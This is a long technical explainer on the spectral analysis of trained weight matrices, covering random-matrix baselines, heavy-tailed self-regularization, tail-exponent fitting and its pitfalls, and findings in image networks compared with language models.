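# Spectral analysis of language model weights compared with image models

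## Weight matrices, singular values and the random baseline

A neural network consists mostly of weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers that each turn one list of numbers into another. The entries start out random, and training adjusts them in many small steps until the network does its task well. Spectral analysis compares the trained matrices with random matrices of the same shape, without using any training data or test questions. Any differences are probably due to training.

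The approach first drew attention with networks trained on images. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) examined image classifiers such as AlexNet and Inception. They found that the weights of nearly every large modern network departed from randomness in a similar way, with a long, slowly thinning tail of large values. They argued that training itself produces this tail, a theory they call heavy-tailed self-regularization, and speculated that all large, well-optimised networks would have one. A later form of the theory also holds that heavier tails mark better-trained layers. Language models are an obvious test because they are also large, but learn from text and have different kinds of layer. One question is whether their weights have the same heavy tail. If they do, a second is whether the tail is evidence of how the models learn or could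 result from quite different processes. Answering either question requires knowing what a weight matrix looks like before training.

### Singular values and the spectrum

Let W be a weight matrix with m rows and n columns. Its singular value decomposition is W = USVᵀ. The matrices U and V are orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. S has non-negative numbers on its diagonal, called the singular values, and zeros everywhere else. Transposing W does not change its nonzero singular values, so this section assumes that m is at least n.

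The matrices in the formula act on the input from right to left. Vᵀ splits the input into components along n perpendicular directions, S multiplies each component by its singular value, and U turns the result into output directions. A singular value is therefore the factor by which W stretches the input along one of these n directions, which are the singular vectors. A singular value of 3 triples the component along its direction, while one near zero nearly removes it.

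The spectrum of the layer is the distribution of the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of W. (Some papers first divide WᵀW by the longer side of W, which only rescales the eigenvalues.) The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the squared entries of W, but how that total is divided among them depends on the arrangement and signs of the entries. For example, a 2×2 matrix filled with ones has singular values 2 and 0. Flipping the sign of one entry makes both √2. The total is still 4, but the first matrix maps one input direction to zero, while the second scales all directions equally. Spectral analysis is mostly about such differences in larger matrices.

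### The spectrum of an untrained layer

A freshly initialised layer typically has independent random entries with mean zero and some standard deviation s. It would be natural to expect no particular pattern in its singular values, but there is a very regular one. Each column is a vector of length about s√m. If the n columns stood exactly at right angles, the matrix would stretch every input by the same factor, s√m. Random columns are only nearly perpendicular. Every pair overlaps a little, the overlaps accumulate over n columns, and so the columns reinforce one another along some input directions and partly cancel along others. This spreads the singular values by about s√n to either side, and in a large matrix they fill the range

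s(√m − √n) to s(√m + √n).

Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur worked out the full distribution in 1967. If λ₋ and λ₊ are the squares of the two edges above, the density of eigenvalues between them is

ρ(λ) = √((λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)) / (2πs²nλ),

and outside them it is zero. Only the shape of the matrix and the size of its entries enter the formula.

With s = 0.02, a random 768×768 matrix has singular values from 0 to 1.11, and a random 3072×768 matrix has singular values from 0.55 to 1.66. The density for the square matrix is a quarter circle, highest at zero. Because singular values cannot be negative, a trained square matrix cannot have any below the random range. In a trained 3072×768 matrix, a singular value below 0.55, such as 0.3, would not have arisen by chance.

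The law's overall shape requires only independent entries with finite variance, which need not follow a bell curve. A finite fourth moment, a somewhat stronger limit on extreme values, keeps stray eigenvalues from appearing beyond the edges. Martin and Mahoney note that in a finite matrix the largest eigenvalue fluctuates around the upper edge by an amount that shrinks as the shorter side to the power −2/3. For layers whose shorter side is at least 400, they put the deviation at 0.02 or less, in units where the edge lies between 1 and 4. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) compared three language models with the law in *Small Singular Values Matter* and describe the match at random initialisation as precise.

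### Outliers and the threshold for seeing them

The simplest model of a trained weight matrix is a random matrix plus a pattern. Suppose a layer learns to respond to one input pattern v with one output pattern u, where both are unit vectors. This adds θuvᵀ to the random matrix, where θ is the strength of the response. The added matrix has a single nonzero singular value, θ. A few such patterns add up to a low-rank signal.

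One might guess that the signal becomes visible once θ exceeds the upper edge of the noise. The true threshold is lower. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, derived it for large rectangular matrices, and rescaled to entries of standard deviation s it is

θ > s(mn)^(1/4).

For the 768×768 example this comes to 0.55, half the upper edge of 1.11, and for the 3072×768 example to 0.78. The signal gets help from the noise: the largest singular vector of the combined matrix tilts towards v and also picks up whatever random stretching lies nearby. For a square matrix the outlier lands at θ + s²m/θ, so a signal of strength 1.0 gives a singular value of about 1.31, clearly outside the bulk. (The bulk is the part of a trained spectrum that still fits the Marchenko-Pastur law, and an outlier is a singular value beyond either of its edges.)

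The same theory predicts how much of the true pattern the outlier's singular vector recovers. At strength 1.0, the squared overlap between the two is about 0.69. At strength 0.6, just over the threshold, the squared overlap drops to 0.15 and the singular value is 1.112, too close to the edge to distinguish from it in a real matrix. Below the threshold, the overlap of the top singular vector with the pattern goes to zero as the matrix grows. A clean Marchenko-Pastur spectrum therefore rules out strong separate patterns in the layer, but the layer may still have learned weak ones.

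Training can also weaken a direction. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, studied random matrices in which a few directions along one side have a different variance from the rest. When that is the shorter side, a direction produces an outlier above the bulk if its variance is more than 1 + √(n/m) times the common variance, and an outlier below the bulk if it is less than 1 − √(n/m) times. For a 3072×768 matrix the two thresholds are 1.5 and 0.5. Halving the scale of one direction cuts its variance to a quarter, and the resulting singular value is about 0.45, below the bulk's lower edge of 0.55. In a square matrix the lower threshold is zero, so shrinking a direction never separates it from the others. Shrinking one direction along the longer side has no visible effect on the singular values either.

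These are limits for infinitely large matrices, but they are good approximations at realistic sizes. Baik and Silverstein filled a 1000×2000 matrix with random values of +1 and −1 and gave three directions the variances 0.1, 3 and 4. The theory predicted three separated eigenvalues at 0.044, 3.75 and 4.67, and a bulk between 0.086 and 2.91. They observed the separated eigenvalues at 0.046, 3.76 and 4.67.

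The thresholds apply only to this type of noise, though. Some networks start from random orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1. Adding a signal of any strength to such a matrix produces two outliers, one above 1 and one below, as Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi show. For a signal of strength 0.5, they are 1.28 and 0.78. A square layer that started this way can therefore have outliers below 1, so an analyst has to know the initialisation before choosing the baseline.

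The standard deviation s of the "noise part" of a trained layer is also unknown, and the edges scale with it. Staats and colleagues estimate it from the variance of the trained entries, because regularisation (a penalty on large weights) has shrunk some matrices well below their starting scale. But outliers also add to this variance. One singular value of 10 in the 768×768 example raises the estimate of s by 19 per cent and moves the upper edge from 1.11 to 1.32, which might hide a weaker outlier. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) instead estimates the noise level from the median squared singular value, which a few extreme values hardly change. The paper describes its threshold as approximate, since trained weights are not random Gaussian matrices and may have heavy tails.

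### Heavy tails

"A bulk plus a few outliers" describes some trained layers well. Martin and Mahoney trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs, and tracked the eigenvalues of one 512×512 layer. Before training, the eigenvalues ended sharply at about 3.2. After training, the bulk was about as wide, but several eigenvalues lay beyond it, the largest near 7.2.

In the larger image networks they found no such division, and the eigenvalues run from the crowded region into a long tail without a gap or an edge. A spectrum has a heavy tail if the density of its large eigenvalues falls more slowly than an exponential. In the ideal case it follows a power law, with density proportional to λ^(−α). If the tail exponent α is 3, doubling the eigenvalue cuts the density to an eighth, whether from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100. With an exponential, each doubling would cut the density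 by a larger factor than the one before. A smaller α means a heavier tail. Estimating α from a few hundred eigenvalues takes some care.

When the bulk of the spectrum has a clear edge, it makes sense to count the outliers beyond it and treat each as a separate thing the layer has learned. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) describes the heavy-tailed case as one with correlations on every size scale and no clean separation between bulk and outliers, so any count depends on where the analyst draws the line. Martin and Mahoney's theory treats the two cases as successive phases of training. They can be hard to tell apart in a single matrix, because a few dozen outliers of gradually decreasing size may look much like a power law when there are only 768 eigenvalues.

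### Light-tailed entries, heavy-tailed spectrum

One simple possible explanation for a heavy-tailed spectrum is that the matrix has some very large entries. If the entries are independent and follow a power law with density proportional to 1/x^(1+μ), then for μ below 4 the spectrum has a power-law tail with α = 1 + μ/2. For μ above 4, the spectrum follows the Marchenko-Pastur law in the limit of large matrices.

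Trained networks seem to get their heavy-tailed spectra from correlations between weights rather than from heavy-tailed entries. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025), which builds on Martin and Mahoney's measurements, reports that trained weight matrices have strongly heavy-tailed spectra while their entries are not heavy-tailed. It is easy to construct a matrix with both properties. If the squared singular values in S follow a power law and U and V are random rotations, every entry of USVᵀ is a sum of hundreds of small contributions. As long as no singular value dominates, the entries are close to normally distributed, and a histogram of them cannot show the correlations that produce the heavy tail.

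The entries of language models' weight matrices don't always stay Gaussian during training. *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023), from the AI company Conjecture, tracked Pythia, a family of open language models with copies saved throughout training. The entries start out Gaussian. In the attention layers' query, key and value matrices, they shift towards a logistic distribution at around step 20,000 of 140,000, while the entries of the attention-output matrix stay mostly Gaussian. A logistic distribution has exponential tails, which are light enough that a matrix of independent logistic entries would still have a Marchenko-Pastur spectrum. But the paper also found stray entries further out than either a logistic or a power-law fit would predict, so "light-tailed" describes the great majority of entries but perhaps not the most extreme ones.

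A few very large entries can produce outliers by themselves. A single large entry is a rank-one signal whose strength is the size of the entry, so the threshold given above applies. For a 768×768 matrix, it is about 28 standard deviations. Entries that large are unlikely, but several smaller ones in the same row or column can combine to the same effect. The standard check is to shuffle the entries at random and recompute the singular values, which keeps every entry but destroys the correlations between them. If the shuffled matrix follows the Marchenko-Pastur law, the original tail came from the arrangement of the entries. If outliers remain, they come from abnormally large entries. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports such outliers at the point where a network's test accuracy collapses. Conjecture's *Addendum* uses a related control, in which a Gaussian or logistic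 distribution is fitted to the entries and the singular values are compared with those of a new matrix of the same shape drawn from that distribution. Because this also replaces the extreme entries, it cannot separate their effect from that of the correlations, as shuffling can.

### The layers under comparison

The typical layer of an image network is convolutional. It slides a small window, the kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sums at every position. Its weights form a four-way array (output channels, input channels, window height, window width), which has to be turned into matrices before its singular values can be compared with the random baseline. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) cuts the array into one matrix for each position in the window, so a 3×3 kernel gives nine. The alternative is a single matrix with one row per output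 channel and the other three dimensions flattened into columns. The choice changes the baseline. With 256 channels in and out, the nine matrices are square and their random singular values start at zero. The flattened matrix is 256×2304 and its random singular values range from 32s to 64s, where s is the standard deviation of the entries, so trained singular values can also fall below the random range. Many image networks also end in fully connected layers, whose weights are already matrices, and Martin and Mahoney's original evidence came from these layers.

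Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, alternate attention layers with feed-forward layers. An attention layer moves information between tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices each turn a token's vector into a new one, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information the first receives from the second. The value matrix produces the vectors that carry this information, and the attention-output matrix maps the result back into the form that the rest of the network uses. In many models all four matrices are square, so no singular values can fall below the bulk. But in Meta's Llama the key and value matrices are rectangular, and Staats and colleagues found outliers below the bulk's lower edge in both. Vision transformers use the same four matrices on patches of an image,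 so a difference between image networks and language models may be due to the difference between convolution and attention.

The feed-forward layer works on each token separately. An up-projection maps the token's vector into a larger space, typically about four times as wide. A nonlinear function then acts on every coordinate, and a down-projection maps the result back to the original width. Llama and many other recent models add a third matrix, the gate-projection, whose output multiplies that of the up-projection coordinate by coordinate before the down-projection. All of these matrices are rectangular, like the 3072×768 example, so training can push their singular values past both ends of the random range.

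## How a tail exponent is measured and what distorts it

Most comparisons of heavy tails use one number per layer, the tail exponent α. Its value depends on where the analyst decides the tail begins and how they arrange the layer's weights into a matrix, so two groups can get quite different exponents from the same weights.

### Fitting the tail

*Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) sets out the standard procedure for measuring a tail exponent in data such as city populations and earthquake intensities. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) applies this procedure to weight matrices, using the WeightWatcher program.

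The analyst starts with the eigenvalues of WᵀW. A power law rarely holds for all of them, so the next step is to choose a cut-off λmin and keep only the n eigenvalues above it. If their density falls as λ^(−α), the logarithms ln(λᵢ/λmin) follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/(α − 1). Setting this equal to the observed mean gives the maximum-likelihood estimate

α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin).

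Suppose 50 eigenvalues lie above the cut-off and their mean log-ratio is 0.4. Then α = 1 + 1/0.4 = 3.5. The standard error is about (α − 1)/√n, here 0.35, so two such layers with measured exponents of 3.5 and 3.8 may have the same true exponent. With 50 eigenvalues, the error grows from 0.14 at α = 2 to 0.71 at α = 6, which fits the experience of Martin and colleagues that the method works very well between 2 and 4 and is imprecise for larger exponents. These errors are approximate because the formula assumes independent observations, and the eigenvalues of a single matrix are not independent.

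The hard part is choosing the cut-off. A cut-off that is too low lets part of the bulk into the fit and biases α, while one that is too high leaves few eigenvalues to fit. Clauset and colleagues recommend fitting α above every candidate cut-off and choosing the one with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the data and the fitted law. In their simulations, about 50 observations were enough to estimate α when the cut-off was known, but finding a good cut-off took about 1,000 observations in the tail. They made the cut-off test deliberately difficult, but a 768×768 matrix has only 768 eigenvalues, most of them outside the tail. An older approach is to plot α against the cut-off and look for a plateau, but Thamm and colleagues found none in the tails of image networks.

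Estimates of α are unreliable for very small layers. In *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) trained 100 small networks on images of handwritten digits. The final layer of each network has only ten eigenvalues, and its α averaged 3.8. The standard error of that average was 0.81, compared with 0.04 or less for the other five layers. Across 100 networks, this implies a standard deviation of about 8 between individual estimates, about twice the average.

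Some groups avoid the search for a cut-off. In *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics*, Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) place it at the peak of the eigenvalue histogram for some fits, which they found faster and more stable. In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) choose the number of tail eigenvalues in advance and use the Hill estimator, which they describe as more reliable than maximum likelihood for tuning networks. But the Hill estimator is the same formula as above, so any gain must come from how they set the cut-off.

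The choice of cut-off affects α even for a matrix with no learned structure. With the cut-off at the median eigenvalue, the formula gives α of about 2.1 for a large square matrix of pure noise. Mason-Williams and colleagues instead ran WeightWatcher, which searches for the cut-off, on 10,000 untrained 512×512 layers. Only a small share scored between 2 and 6, the range associated with well-trained layers in heavy-tailed self-regularization theory. The layers typically scored well above 6, probably because the search moved the cut-off towards the edge of the bulk, where the density drops steeply. A rule such as "α above 6 means undertrained" therefore makes sense only for a specified fitting method.

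### Testing whether the tail is a power law

The formula gives an exponent for any set of positive numbers, whether or not they follow a power law. A straight line on a log-log plot is weak evidence that they do. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential distribution, and all three looked roughly straight. They recommend two checks. The first is to generate many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and measure how much they differ from it by chance. They reject the power law if no more than a tenth of these data sets differ from it as much as the real data do. The second is a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under the power law and under a rival distribution.

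The exponential is the natural alternative to test against a power law, since a heavy tail by definition decays more slowly than an exponential. A second alternative is the exponentially truncated power law, with density proportional to λ^(−β)e^(−cλ). It resembles a power law for eigenvalues well below 1/c, while the exponential factor dominates at larger values. Its β is not interchangeable with α, because the exponential factor accounts for part of the tail's steepness. Martin and colleagues use "truncated power law" differently, to mean a plain power law that stops at the largest observed eigenvalue.

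The truncated form reduces to the plain power law when c = 0, so it always fits at least as well. A likelihood-ratio test can therefore provide evidence for truncation or be inconclusive, but it can't provide evidence for the plain law. Yang and colleagues found that the truncated fits were more robust on poorly trained transformers.

These tests are usually inconclusive for individual layers of large networks. Mason-Williams and colleagues ran them on two image networks (the convolutional ResNet34 and a vision transformer) and three language models (GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and Pythia-1B). In 78 to 92 per cent of each network's layers, neither a power law nor an exponential fit significantly better than the other. When the power law was compared with a log-normal, the share of layers with no significant difference was 73 per cent in ResNet34 and 100 per cent in the two larger language models.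 Truncating the power law significantly improved the fit in 38 per cent of ResNet34's layers but only 3 per cent of Pythia-1B's.

These results mostly reflect a shortage of eigenvalues, not an absence of heavy tails. When the same group pooled the eigenvalues of their 100 small image networks, they had 51,200 for each of five layers, enough for the tests to be decisive. The power law fit clearly better than the exponential in all five layers. It fit clearly worse than the log-normal, the truncated power law and the stretched exponential, which falls more slowly than an ordinary exponential. So the tails in these networks were heavy, but they were not power laws.

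*Early-stopping for Transformer model training* (2025) reports the same difficulty for the query, key and value matrices of transformers. A power law fits some of them significantly better than an exponential does, but the paper chooses the power law over the log-normal on theoretical grounds, because no test can distinguish the two without a very large sample. It is safest to read α as a measure of how slowly the observed tail decays. It gives little information about eigenvalues beyond the fitted range.

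### One tail, several exponents

Papers also differ in how they define the exponent. If the density of eigenvalues falls as λ^(−α), the number of eigenvalues above λ falls as λ^(−(α−1)). Setting that number equal to k shows that the k-th largest eigenvalue falls as k^(−1/(α−1)). A singular value is the square root of an eigenvalue, so the k-th largest singular value falls as k^(−1/(2(α−1))). *HTMuon* (Pang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) states the same relation in reverse, with α = 1 + 1/(2s) for singular values proportional to k^(−s).

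| What the exponent describes | Size of the exponent | When α = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Density of eigenvalues | α | 3.5 |
| Number of eigenvalues above a given size | α − 1 | 2.5 |
| Density of singular values | 2α − 1 | 6 |
| Number of singular values above a given size | 2(α − 1) | 5 |
| k-th largest singular value, as a power of k | 1/(2(α − 1)) | 0.2 |

All five numbers in the last column describe the same tail. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail in the first four rows, but a lighter one in the last row. With an exponent of 0.2, the singular values decline slowly, and the 32nd largest is still half the largest.

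Mason-Williams and colleagues print the estimator as n / Σ ln(λᵢ/λmin), without the "1 +", which would change the exponent in the example from 3.5 to 2.5. Their reported values come from WeightWatcher, so the term is probably missing only from the printed formula, but anyone who reimplemented that formula would get exponents that are too low by one.

### Other summaries of a spectrum

The largest eigenvalue, λmax, is the square of the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. Doubling every weight quadruples λmax but leaves α unchanged, because α doesn't depend on the overall size of the weights.

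The stable rank is the sum of all eigenvalues divided by the largest. A matrix with ten equal singular values and no others has a stable rank of 10. For pure noise, the stable rank depends on the matrix's shape and is about 192 for a 768×768 matrix and 341 for a 3072×768 one. If the noise entries have standard deviation 0.02, a single outlier singular value of 10 lowers the stable rank of the square matrix from 192 to about 3.4.

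Outliers have much less effect on α, because each eigenvalue enters the formula through its logarithm. In the example with 50 tail eigenvalues, multiplying the largest by ten lowers α only from 3.5 to 3.24. Two layers can therefore have similar exponents but very different stable ranks.

Martin and colleagues combine shape and scale in a weighted alpha, which is α times the logarithm of λmax, averaged over the layers of a network. Layers with larger weights count for more, so the result is sensitive to details of scaling. In most layers of OpenAI's first GPT model, λmax is roughly between 10 and 100, but in the embedding layer, which turns words into vectors, it is about 100,000. With base-10 logarithms, α is therefore multiplied by about 5 in the embedding layer and by roughly 1 to 2 in most others. If λmax is below 1, the logarithm is negative, and a lighter tail lowers the weighted alpha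 instead of raising it.

The scale of a layer's weights can also change without changing what the network does. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider two layers separated by a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Multiplying the first matrix by b and dividing the second by b leaves the outputs unchanged, but it multiplies the two values of λmax by b² and 1/b². The weighted alpha, averaged over the two layers, changes by (α₁ − α₂) log b, so it stays the same only if the two exponents are equal. The α and stable rank of each layer do not change, so they are safer for comparing networks that start from different weight scales, as image and language models often do.

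### Turning layers into matrices

Martin and colleagues list three ways to obtain the singular values of a convolutional layer: cutting it by kernel position, flattening it, or applying a Fourier transform to the kernel and computing the singular values at each spatial frequency. The Fourier method gives the factors by which the layer stretches a whole image, at least if the image wraps around at its edges. They call it mathematically sound but say it takes too much computation for thousands of layers, and they cut by kernel position instead.

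The weights of a 3×3 convolution with 512 input and 512 output channels can be split into nine 512×512 matrices or flattened into one 512×4608 matrix, and the two choices give different ranges of singular values. If the weights are pure noise with standard deviation s, the singular values run from 0 to 45s for each of the nine matrices and from 45s to 91s for the flattened matrix.

Cutting and flattening also pick up different learned patterns. In the flattened matrix, a single pattern produces an outlier if its strength exceeds about 39s, the rectangular-matrix threshold given earlier. Cutting produces nine square matrices, each with a lower threshold of about 23s, so it is better at revealing patterns concentrated at one position. But a pattern spread evenly over the kernel has only a third of its strength in each square matrix, so its total strength has to exceed about 68s, and flattening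 reveals it better. Two studies of image networks could find different tails only because one cut the kernels and the other flattened them.

Attention layers raise a similar problem. GPT-2's smallest version has 768×768 query, key and value matrices, but its published code stores the three side by side as one 768×2304 matrix. Software that treats every stored matrix as one layer will analyse them together, and the layer counts reported by Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that their software did this. *Early-stopping for Transformer model training* fits the three separately. Researchers can also divide each matrix among the attention heads, which are parts of the layer that work in parallel. This version of GPT-2 has 12 heads per layer, each with a 768×64 block of the query matrix.

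If the entries are pure noise with standard deviation 0.02, the singular values range from 0 to 1.11 in the separate matrix, from 0.41 to 1.51 in the fused matrix and from 0.39 to 0.71 in a single head's block. Fusing adds columns without increasing the number of nonzero eigenvalues, and it mixes matrices that training may have changed by very different amounts. A strong tail in the query matrix could hide the fact that the value matrix is almost random. Splitting by head avoids this mixing but leaves only 64 eigenvalues, of which perhaps a few dozen belong to the tail.

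### Aspect-ratio bias

The shape of a matrix affects its fitted exponent, α, as well as its random range. A long, thin matrix has a narrow random range, so the ratios λᵢ/λmin are close to 1, their logarithms are small, and α is large. For pure noise with the cut-off at the median, the formula gives an α of about 2.1 for a square matrix, 3.5 for a 3072×768 matrix and 3.8 for a 512×100 matrix. In a transformer with square attention matrices and fourfold feed-forward layers, α would therefore differ by about 1.3 between the two even before training.

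Hu and colleagues call this aspect-ratio bias. Their main example is the last layer of a ResNet image classifier with 100 classes, a 512×100 matrix. The usual fit makes this layer look poorly trained, mostly because the matrix is thin. To correct for this, they compare submatrices of the same shape. They slide a window of fixed aspect ratio, usually square, over each weight matrix, compute the eigenvalues in every window, pool them and fit a single exponent. For convolutional layers, they take the windows from the separate matrices for each kernel position, pool over positions, and average the resulting exponents.

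The most direct test used untrained networks, in which every layer should score the same. On freshly initialised ResNet34 and VGG19 image networks, the usual fit gave much higher exponents for some layers than for others, and the exponent of the last layer rose as the network became wider. With fixed-ratio windows the layers were nearly identical, and width made no difference. In a second test, small networks of different widths learned to imitate a known target, so that Hu and colleagues could measure directly how well the trained matrix aligned with it. The correlation between α and alignment was −0.89 with the windows and −0.51 without them. (It should be negative if heavier tails go with better training.)

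Hu and colleagues also tested whether the corrected exponents were more useful. TempBalance, a method for training image networks, gives layers with lighter tails a higher learning rate. Its developers had to leave out thin layers by hand. When Hu and colleagues included these layers, the accuracy of VGG19 on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.19 to 73.22 per cent. With the window method, accuracy was 73.99 per cent without the thin layers and 74.28 per cent with them. These are averages over three runs with standard deviations of up to 0.4 points, so the recovery from 73.22 is more convincing than the small gain over 74.19.

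Hu and colleagues tested the window method on language models by pruning, which sets a large share of the weights to zero. A pruning method called AlphaPruning removes more weights from layers with lighter tails, so an inflated α makes it remove too many from rectangular layers. The researchers removed 80 per cent of the weights of Meta's LLaMA-7B and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The best of 16 combinations of window size and number of windows reduced perplexity from 96.02 to 79.42. The other combinations gave perplexities of up to 99.23, and two were worse than no correction.

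The largest reduction in perplexity was from 2029 to 414, for LLaMA-13B with 70 per cent of the weights removed by size alone. The model was ruined in both cases, since a better pruning method reached about 13 at the same sparsity. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, the correction raised perplexity in four of eight settings, including both with 85 per cent of the weights removed, although the paper's abstract says that the correction uniformly improves the analysis. Pruning is an indirect test, because a layer can tolerate the loss of weights for reasons unrelated to its tail. The untrained networks are better evidence that the bias is real and that the windows remove most of it.

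Using windows makes outliers harder to detect, because each window contains only part of each learned pattern. A rank-one pattern extends over the whole matrix and so appears in every window, as Hu and colleagues argue, but it is weaker there. A 2000×2000 window of a 4096×4096 matrix keeps about 49 per cent of the strength of an evenly spread pattern, while the threshold for an outlier falls only to 70 per cent of its value for the full matrix. A pattern therefore has to be about 1.4 times as strong to stand out from the noise in a window. The correction suits comparisons of exponents between layers of different shapes, but outliers are better counted on the whole matrix.

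## What was found in image networks

The claim about heavy tails in language models began with image classifiers. Martin and Mahoney sorted the spectra of these networks into a sequence of phases, from almost random to heavy-tailed. They took the later phases as a sign of stronger self-regularization, in which training restricts the weights to a narrower set of solutions even without an added penalty. Such a network should also do better on unseen images.

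### The 5+1 phases

In every phase, Martin and Mahoney model the weight matrix as random noise plus a learned signal. The signal grows stronger and more complicated from one phase to the next.

Networks start in the *random-like* phase, where the Marchenko-Pastur law fits the whole spectrum and the largest eigenvalue lies at the edge of the bulk. A trained layer can also look like this if its signal is too weak to produce an outlier. Martin and Mahoney saw random-like spectra in small networks that nevertheless classified new images fairly well.

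A somewhat stronger signal leads to *bleeding-out*. The law still fits most of the spectrum, but more eigenvalues lie just beyond the edge than expected by chance. It is hard to tell whether any particular one belongs to the bulk. Pooling the spectra from training runs with different random starts makes the extra eigenvalues visible as a bump.

In the *bulk+spikes* phase, one or more outliers (the spikes) lie well beyond the bulk. The layer now resembles the simple model of a random matrix plus a few strong patterns, and the edge of the bulk separates strong signal from noise.

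This separation is no longer clear in *bulk-decay*. Many eigenvalues lie beyond any reasonable edge, where the density falls off gradually. An analyst can still fit the Marchenko-Pastur law to part of the spectrum, but the fit is poor at every noise level.

In the *heavy-tailed* phase, the spectrum no longer has an edge. It looks like the spectrum of a random matrix whose entries follow a power law. Martin and Mahoney use such matrices as a model, although the layer's actual weights need not be heavy-tailed. Nearly all eigenvalues remain above zero, so the layer still responds to almost every input direction.

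The "+1" is *rank-collapse*, a failure in which many eigenvalues fall to zero and inputs along the corresponding directions no longer affect the layer's output. Martin and Mahoney regard it as excessive regularisation, and could induce it by adding an extreme penalty on large weights.

They also measure a layer's position in this sequence by dividing the eigenvalue at the bulk's upper edge by the layer's largest eigenvalue. This ratio is 1 for a random matrix and falls as the outliers grow. They set it to zero when they find no edge, so a zero means they judged that the law does not fit.

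Much of the classification is done by eye, and it can be unclear where the edge of the bulk lies even when the outliers are clear. In one layer of a small network, Martin and Mahoney could describe the same spectrum as a bulk with nine outliers or, if they set the edge slightly lower, as a bulk with eighteen.

### LeNet5, AlexNet and Inception

LeNet5, a network from 1998 that reads handwritten digits, is the standard example of bulk+spikes. Martin and Mahoney retrained it to a test accuracy of 99.25 per cent and examined its first fully connected layer, a 2450×500 matrix with 500 eigenvalues. The Marchenko-Pastur law fits the spectrum very well up to an edge at about 3.5. A few eigenvalues lie past the edge, as far as 5, and clear outliers extend to about 25.

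AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the modern use of deep learning for images, has a very different spectrum from LeNet5. The largest eigenvalue of its first fully connected layer is about 30, not much higher than LeNet5's, but the spectrum has no visible edge between the bulk and the tail. For the second fully connected layer, a 4096×4096 matrix, Martin and Mahoney found no good Marchenko-Pastur fit even when they adjusted both the noise level and the aspect ratio. The tail exponents of the three fully connected layers are 2.29, 2.25 and 3.02.

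Martin and Mahoney then fitted power laws to 32 fully connected layers from 17 image networks. Apart from two layers of Inception, all the exponents are between 1.95 and 3.57. Untrained layers typically have exponents well above 6 when the software searches for the cut-off, so these values are very unlikely to be noise. They also compared the power law with an exponential, a stretched exponential, a log-normal and a truncated power law. The truncated power law was the best fit for ten layers, and the plain power law was the best fit for the others.

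For ResNets and DenseNets, two families of deep convolutional networks, the survey included only each network's final layer. It left out their many convolutional layers, which do most of the computation. The 2018 evidence for heavy tails in image networks therefore comes almost entirely from the layers at the end of each network.

Inception's two layers have exponents of 5.26 and 4.48. The spectrum of the first of these has two peaks, and Martin and Mahoney could not tell whether its tail is heavy or only appears so because of the second peak. They suggest that the network might not be fully optimised. Yet Inception is a much more accurate classifier than AlexNet, which has smaller exponents, so a smaller exponent in the final layers doesn't identify the better network when the architectures differ.

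Martin and Mahoney also found that six of 24 rectangular layers had a smallest singular value close to zero, where the Marchenko-Pastur law allows none. In these six layers, the number of near-zero eigenvalues ranged from one to 15 per cent of the spectrum, but the layers still had heavy tails. Training can therefore change both ends of a spectrum, while a tail exponent describes only the upper end.

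### Moving one network through the phases

LeNet5 and AlexNet differ in size, age and training data, so comparing them cannot show what causes a network to reach a particular phase. For a more controlled test, Martin and Mahoney trained a miniature AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and changed only the batch size, the number of images the network processes between weight updates. They used nine batch sizes from 500 down to 2, with ten training runs for each. They added no weight penalty or other explicit regularisation.

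The first fully connected layer, a 4096×384 matrix, went through all five main phases:

| Batch size | Spectrum of the first fully connected layer |
|---|---|
| 250 and above | Random-like |
| 100 | Bleeding-out |
| 32 | Bulk+spikes |
| Below 32 | Increasing bulk-decay |
| 2 | Consistent with heavy-tailed |

The second fully connected layer showed only four of the five phases other than rank-collapse. Martin and Mahoney attribute all six phases to batch size in the abstract of *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models*, but rank-collapse required an extreme weight penalty.

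Test accuracy rose as the batches became smaller. Researchers already knew that networks trained with very large batches often do worse on new data, a puzzle called the generalisation gap. Martin and Mahoney explain the gap by self-regularization. They argue that large batches average away fine correlations in the data, while small batches let the network learn them, which produces both the heavier tail and the better accuracy.

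The experiment shows that the training procedure alone can move a layer from a random-like spectrum to a strongly structured one. It is weaker evidence that the change in the spectrum causes the better accuracy. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so one pass through the data takes 100 updates at batch size 500 and 25,000 at batch size 2. The learning rate stayed at 0.01 throughout, so the networks trained with large batches had far less opportunity to change their weights. Their accuracy on the training images also fell once the batch size exceeded about 100, which suggests they were undertrained. A heavier tail could therefore be a by-product of more training.

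The heavy-tailed label at batch size 2 is also tentative. Martin and Mahoney based it on the spectrum's changed curvature and the nearly closed gap between the bulk and the outliers. With only 384 eigenvalues per run, a bulk with widely spread outliers would look much the same.

### Ranking image models without test data

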